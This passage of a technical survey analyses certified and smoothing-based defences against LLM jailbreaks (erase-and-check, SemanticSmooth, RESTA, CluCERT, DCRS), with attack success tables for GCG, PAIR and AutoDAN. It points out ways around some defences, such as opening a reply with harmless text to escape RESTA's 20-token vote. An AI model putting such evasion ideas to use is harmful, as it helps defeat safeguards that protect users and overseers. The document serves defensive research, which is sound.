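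Chen and colleagues interpret erase-and-check as randomized smoothing with an extremely small threshold. Suppose the defence picked uniformly at random from N versions of the prompt, including the complete prompt. If the filter flagged just one version, the average score would be 1/N, so flagging a prompt whenever the filter flags any version is the same as setting the threshold τ to 1/N. For a 36-token prompt at d = 20, τ is 0.048 in the suffix mode, 0.0019 in the insertion mode and about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ in the infusion mode.

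The certified version calculates the average exactly by trying every possible deletion, so it involves no randomness, even though the paper describes the method as randomly deleting tokens. In the infusion mode, random sampling would need about 250 billion samples for a 99% chance of finding a single flagged version, several times as many checks as trying every version once.

The proof also uses more information than the knapsack argument. A clean score is an average, so it does not show which versions the filter flagged. In suffix mode, a score of 1/21 could mean that the filter flagged only the request with its last five words missing. If an attacker then added 20 tokens to the full request, erase-and-check would not recover that version. The guarantee holds because the defender knows the filter's answer on the original prompt, which erase-and-check can recover after any attack within the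 budget.

### When the added text makes the request harmless

One harmful prompt in AdvBench asks for a step-by-step guide to making a homemade bomb. Adding the word "shelter" at the end makes the request harmless. Erase-and-check in suffix mode must still flag it, even at d = 1, because erasing "shelter" restores the harmful prompt. A better filter would not help, because if it flags the original prompt, the guarantee requires erase-and-check to flag every continuation of up to d tokens.

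The other modes create more of these cases. "Which mushrooms should I not serve to someone I hate" is an odd question but safe to answer, and a question about what not to mix with bleach is sensible. A filter might reasonably flag either question if the word "not" were removed, and the infusion mode would then have to flag the complete question too. None of the published examples of safe prompts is of this kind, so the measured false alarm rates do not measure how often this would happen.

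Certificates from random deletion have the same problem. In an example from the RS-Del paper by Huang and colleagues, a sentiment classifier with a certified radius of 1 on "He likes cat" must give "He loves cat" and "He hates cat" the same label.

For suffixes, the certified radius can be infinite. With no limit on d, erase-and-check's suffix mode runs the filter on every beginning of the prompt. A harmful request that the filter flags then stays flagged however much text follows, but a request with no flagged beginning has no guarantee. Smoothing with a fixed, noise-free prefix approaches the same all-or-nothing result as β nears 1, and Chen and colleagues warn that such an infinite radius can be misleading. For example, a detector that correctly passes a bomb request followed by "do not answer this question" cannot have a certified radius as long as that suffix.

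## Paraphrasing the prompt or adding noise to its embedding

Masking, replacing or deleting tokens can destroy the one word a request depends on. Two other kinds of defence are meant to randomize a prompt without garbling it. One uses a language model to reword the prompt, and the other keeps the words but adds noise to their embeddings, the numbers that represent them inside the model.

### SemanticSmooth

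Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, keep SmoothLLM's vote but use rewritten copies instead of misspelt ones. Their defence, SemanticSmooth, can rewrite a prompt in seven ways: correcting the spelling, putting the verbs in the past tense, swapping in synonyms, translating the text into French, summarizing it, paraphrasing it, or reformatting it with headings and lists. The defended model rewrites the prompt ten times and answers each copy. GPT-3.5 then judges whether each answer is a refusal, and the user gets a random answer from the majority. One prompt therefore takes about thirty model calls.

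The best rewrite depends on the prompt. Spelling correction alters much of a GCG suffix but little of a PAIR prompt. Summarising may remove the fictional story that PAIR wraps around a request, but it may also remove important details from an ordinary instruction. Ji and colleagues therefore train a small network to choose the rewrites for each prompt. The network receives a reward when the model refuses an attack or answers an ordinary instruction correctly. It learned to favour summaries and reformatting for attacks, and spelling and verb changes for ordinary prompts.

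The table gives results for Vicuna-13B with attacks prepared against the undefended model. The last column shows the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older model.

| Defence | GCG success | PAIR success | AutoDAN success | Instruction accuracy | Preferred answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 46.8% | 86.9% |
| SmoothLLM, swaps | 0% | 46% | 56% | 18.7% | 58.7% |
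| Erase-and-check, suffix mode | 0% | 10% | 2% | 22.9% | 62.8% |
| Spelling only | 14% | 52% | 50% | 42.9% | 81.9% |
| Summary only | 4% | 28% | 28% | 29.1% | 63.1% |
| Random choice of rewrite | 8% | 44% | 44% | 30.7% | 68.2% |
| Learned choice | 2% | 20% | 26% | 44.2% | 84.4% |

Most of the benefit comes from the learned choice. With a random choice, SemanticSmooth does about as well against PAIR as SmoothLLM and still reduces the model's instruction accuracy by a third. The network was trained on other prompts from GCG, PAIR and the same instruction set, so AutoDAN and the last column are fairer tests. Instruction accuracy also fell only slightly on GPT-3.5, from 60.8% to 58.7%, but on Llama 2 it fell from 44.7% to 31.1%.

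Ji and colleagues also let PAIR and AutoDAN attack the defended system directly. On Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 34% of the requests and AutoDAN on 42%, compared with 76% and 90% without a defence. Both succeeded more often than the transferred prompts did. On Llama 2, the defence reduced PAIR's success rate from 16% to 2% and AutoDAN's from 36% to 18%. On GPT-3.5, it reduced PAIR's from 52% to 20%. Ji and colleagues report no direct attack with GCG.

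They also used the rewrites to find out what GCG suffixes mean to a model. Vicuna paraphrased one string of apparent gibberish as a request to use mathematical concepts with humour, and its answer to the original prompt offered "mathematical equations (in a humorous way)". Human judges who saw one answer and two paraphrased prompts picked the prompt that belonged to the answer 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Of 100 paraphrases, 17 dropped the suffix, and most of the others turned it into a readable instruction, such as a request for a poem or for computer code. Paraphrasing can therefore preserve part of an attack in plain English, but GCG still succeeded on only 12% of requests when every copy was a paraphrase.

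Fluent jailbreaks are a harder test. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) collected 100 role-plays, invented personas and similar prompts, mostly from public sources, and tested them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Four of the models refused all 100 without any defence. On the other two, the jailbreaks' success rate was higher with SemanticSmooth, using seven copies, than without it: 62.5% against 56% on Granite 4.1, and 32% against 24% on Phi-4. Chance could explain both increases, since each model had 100 conversations without the defence and 200 with it, but there is no sign that the defence helped.

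### Why there is no bound for paraphrase

Ji and colleagues claim no certificate for SemanticSmooth, and the knapsack method shows why one would be difficult to get.

The method needs the probability of every text z under both the clean and the attacked prompt. One line of arithmetic gives these probabilities for masking, but for paraphrasing they come from a language model. A defender with access to that model can calculate p(z|x) for one prompt and one text by multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens, but this doesn't give the probability for any other prompt. "Tell me how to pick a lock" has about 350,000 versions with one token changed, and no symmetry lets the defender treat them as a single case.

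Two similar prompts are also not guaranteed to have any paraphrases in common. Ji and colleagues sample only from the most likely tokens that together make up half of the probability at each step, so all other continuations have a probability of exactly 0. A small change to the prompt can therefore reduce the probability of a common paraphrase to 0. If the two prompts share no paraphrases, the lower bound is 0 even when the clean score is perfect.

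When the budget counts tokens, a paraphraser that preserves meaning has a worst-case bound of 0 for even one arbitrary substitution. One substitution can turn "pick a lock" into "pick a peach", and a good paraphraser should never give these two requests the same wording. Masking avoids a bound of 0 only because it sometimes hides the word that differs.

A budget limited to changes that preserve the meaning would exclude the peach. The defender would then need a precise rule for which prompts count as equivalent, and a proof that the paraphraser treats them all nearly alike. The proof would also have to cover prompts that instruct the paraphraser, for instance to copy the text word for word. Masking noise avoids this problem because the prompt's content does not affect which tokens are masked.

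Masking the prompt before paraphrasing it would restore the guarantee, because the paraphraser then counts as part of the base function, like the repair models in self-denoised smoothing. But masking removes words from the prompt, which paraphrasing was supposed to avoid.

### RESTA

Before processing a prompt, a language model uses a table to replace each token with an embedding, a list of usually several thousand numbers. The model learns this table during training, and tokens with similar uses often get similar embeddings. Each embedding is a point in a high-dimensional space, and a small random shift of each point may leave the prompt intelligible to the model.

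*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence called RESTA, which makes ten noisy copies of the embeddings of the user's message and leaves the system's own instructions unchanged. The model predicts the next token of the reply from each copy, and RESTA chooses the most common prediction. It adds that token, without noise, to all ten copies and repeats the vote for the following token. After 20 tokens it stops voting and completes the reply from the original, noise-free prompt. This saves computation, and it relies on the model's tendency to keep refusing once it has opened a reply with a refusal. Unlike SmoothLLM, RESTA needs no judge.

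Hase and colleagues tried four kinds of noise. Gaussian noise can shift an embedding in any direction. "Hard directional" noise changes only the embedding's length, in case its direction carries the meaning, though strong enough noise can reverse it. "Soft directional" noise changes the embedding's larger numbers more, and orthogonal noise moves the embedding only at right angles to its original direction. The table gives results with hard directional noise on Vicuna-13B, where σ is the strength of the noise. The scores for preferred answers use a different comparison model from the SemanticSmooth scores.

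| Defence | GCG success | PAIR success | Preferred answers | Instruction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 84.1% | 61.5% | 47% |
| SmoothLLM | 7% | 65.8% | 27.8% | 24% |
| RESTA, σ = 0.4 | not listed | 50% | 60.5% | 44.4% |
| RESTA, σ = 0.8 | 9% | not listed | 57.7% | 31.4% |
| RESTA, σ = 1.0 | 2% | 30.4% | 50.3% | 27.5% |

RESTA clearly did better than SmoothLLM on preferred answers, but at σ = 1.0 it reduced instruction accuracy almost as much as SmoothLLM, and at a lower σ half of the PAIR prompts succeeded. The embedding noise seems to matter as well as the vote. When Hase and colleagues kept the token-by-token vote but changed characters instead of embeddings, GCG still succeeded on 44% of prompts.

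For RandomSearch, Hase and colleagues report soft directional noise on Vicuna, which lowered the success rate from 96% to 44%, and orthogonal noise on Llama 2, which lowered it from 69% to 0%. A real defender would have to pick one kind of noise before knowing the attack. (The Llama 2 result is also less impressive than it looks, because changing 2% of the characters had the same effect.)

All the attack prompts came from JailbreakBench, which had prepared them without RESTA in place. An attacker who knew about RESTA could exploit the switch after 20 tokens, for example by asking the model to start with a harmless paragraph about the history of locks. The vote would cover only the harmless opening, and the model would generate the rest of the reply from the intact attack prompt.

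### What noise on embeddings can guarantee

The Gaussian formula from image classification also holds for embeddings, provided that the two prompts have the same number of tokens and that ordinary Gaussian noise is the only thing the rest of the system sees. The relevant distance is the Euclidean distance between the two complete sequences of embeddings, and the bound stays at or above the threshold up to a distance of

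σ · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ)).

None of the RESTA results above has such a guarantee, and Hase and colleagues do not claim one. Hard directional noise keeps each embedding on the straight line through it and the origin. Two different tokens generally lie on different lines, which meet only at the origin, so the noise almost never moves both to the same point and the lower bound is 0. Orthogonal noise has the same problem, except that it keeps each embedding on a flat surface instead of a line. The soft noise distributions of different tokens do overlap, but their shape depends on the token, so the formula above doesn't apply. Even with ordinary Gaussian noise, a guarantee could cover only the first 20 tokens of a reply, because RESTA generates the rest from the noise-free prompt.

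*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) calls the standard Gaussian assumptions "ill-defined for token inputs" because a vocabulary is discrete. This is slightly overstated, since noise on embeddings is well defined and the proof holds for it. However, the certified distance is hard to interpret because it is measured between embeddings, while an attacker types words.

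An attacker who can only type text is limited to the embeddings in the embedding table. If the certified distance is 0.5 and the nearest other token is 0.8 away, the certificate covers only the original prompt. To cover every possible substitution of one token, the certified distance must be at least the distance from the original token to the farthest token in the table. If d substitutions each move an embedding by δ, the total distance is δ√d.

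To estimate how much noise this takes, suppose for simplicity that all 50,257 tokens are the same distance δ apart and the clean score is 0.99. At a threshold of 1/2, certifying one substitution requires σ to be at least δ/2.33. With that much noise, a noisy embedding is closer to any given wrong token than to the right one 12% of the time, so an average of about 6,000 wrong tokens are closer at each position in the prompt. The model would have to work out the request from context and still get 99% of the noisy copies right. With the detector threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, σ can be as low as δ/6.2, which reduces the average to about 45 wrong tokens. Embedding noise therefore looks more promising for a very sensitive detector than for a majority vote.

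Embedding distance is also a poor measure of harm. Words with opposite meanings often appear in the same contexts and can have similar embeddings, while a harmless misspelling may split into tokens far from the original. Inserting a token changes the sequence length, which leaves the distance undefined without padding.

### CluCERT

Two lines of work from 2026 try to get certificates while limiting the damage to the text. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaces random words with synonyms instead of blanks. It first uses a language model to pick out the most important words and drops the rest. It then makes 1,000 copies of the shortened text with some words replaced by synonyms, groups the copies by meaning, and keeps only the largest group. The model's answers to the copies in that group determine the result.

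The theorem allows the attacker to change up to d words to any other words, so it is not limited to synonyms as SAFER's guarantee is. It states that the probability of any answer changes by at most

γ · Δ,

where Δ is the term from Levine and Feizi's bound, the probability that at least one changed word stays visible. The new factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and is meant to describe how often a visible change alters the answer. An answer gets a certificate if its lead over every other answer is more than 2γΔ.

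The table gives the average number of word changes that the published certificates cover, with GPT-3.5 as the model. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. All methods used the shortened texts.

| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without grouping | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

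CluCERT was also about 6.8 times as fast as self-denoised smoothing, because looking up synonyms requires no calls to a language model. On AG News with Vicuna, the TextBugger attack, which misspells or swaps words, succeeded 29.8% of the time against CluCERT and 34.4% against self-denoised smoothing. The abstract mentions jailbreak defence, but the experiments cover only text classification and mathematics.

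The proof does not cover the system that produced these numbers, partly because the certificates use a different γ from the theorem. In the appendix, Wang and colleagues define γ as the largest possible value over all pairs of texts and all choices of visible words. They also assume that the repair is deterministic, so each case has a value of 0 or 1, and γ is 1 if even one visible substitution changes one answer. The theorem then reduces to Levine and Feizi's bound. For the certificates, however, they replace γ with the clean score, assuming that the attacker's choice of words is unrelated to where the model is right. Zeng and colleagues used the same approximation for RanMASK, but it fails when an attacker targets the important word.

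The synonyms cause a more basic problem. According to the proof, the clean and the attacked text lead to the same copy if the noise hides every changed word. This is true if a repair model sees only the blank, but CluCERT looks up synonyms of the word being replaced. In the paper's example, an attacker changes "thoughtful" to "polite". The noise might then replace "thoughtful" with "considerate" and "polite" with "courteous", so the two copies differ although neither contains the word that was replaced. A valid bound would have to compare the two lists of synonyms, as SAFER does.

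Keeping only the largest group of copies also invalidates the calculation. Suppose 60% of the copies form one group and get the right answer, while the other 40% form a second group and get a wrong one. The filter keeps only the first group, so the score is 1. If Δ is 0.3, the theorem would guarantee a score of at least 0.7 under attack. But an attack that moves 30% of all copies from the first group to the second makes the second group larger, and the filtered score drops to 0. Wang and colleagues prove that grouping enlarges the radius only if they assume it raises the score of the right answer and lowers all others. Even then, their formula rounds the increase down, so it can be zero.

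Finally, the paper states that the radius counts changes to the shortened text, but an attacker edits the full text. One edit could lead the language model to keep different words, which might change many positions in the shortened text at once. The published radii are therefore better read as a comparison between methods than as proven limits on an attacker.

### Masks and Gaussian noise together

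Masking certificates treat all substitutions alike, whether "lock" becomes "locks" or "peach". *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing*, listed by the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, presents DCRS, a method that keeps a random subset of the tokens and adds Gaussian noise to embeddings. Its certificate depends on both how many tokens the attacker changes and how far their embeddings move. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* applies the Neyman–Pearson approach to a similar mixture of discrete and continuous noise, but for models that take several kinds of input.

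A small calculation with the knapsack method shows what such a combination can gain. (This is a simplified version of the idea, not the theorem from the DCRS paper.) Let the noise mask each token with probability 1/2 and add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the others, and let the attacker change one token. If the noise masks that token, the likelihood ratio is 1. If it stays visible, the ratio depends on where the noisy embedding lies between the old token and the new one. Filling the knapsack in order of the ratio gives these bounds for a clean score of 0.95:

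| Distance between the old and new embedding | Lower bound under attack |
|---|---|
| σ | 0.81 |
| 2σ | 0.62 |
| 3σ | 0.52 |
| No limit | 0.45 |

The last row is the ordinary masking bound, 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45. This is below the threshold of 1/2, so masking alone could not certify this prompt against any substitution, while the combination certifies it against replacements up to about 3σ away. This improvement assumes the same clean score, which the extra noise may lower.

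For suffix attacks, DCRS adds dummy tokens to the prompt and treats the attacker's suffix as a replacement for them. The paper claims certificates for arbitrary suffixes under this fixed-length threat model, so the certificates do not cover a suffix longer than the padding. The finer measure is also less natural here than for substitutions, because the distance is from a dummy token to whatever the attacker writes and so depends on which dummy token the defender chose. If the attacker may write anything, the distances can be large, which in the simplified calculation moves the bound back towards the one for masking alone.

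The DCRS abstract describes the certificate but gives no certified radii or success rates. For the proof to cover a deployed system, the model would have to read only the noisy embeddings throughout its reply. RESTA would violate this condition because it switches to the clean prompt. The deployed system would also have to use the same padding and noise as the system that produced the clean score.
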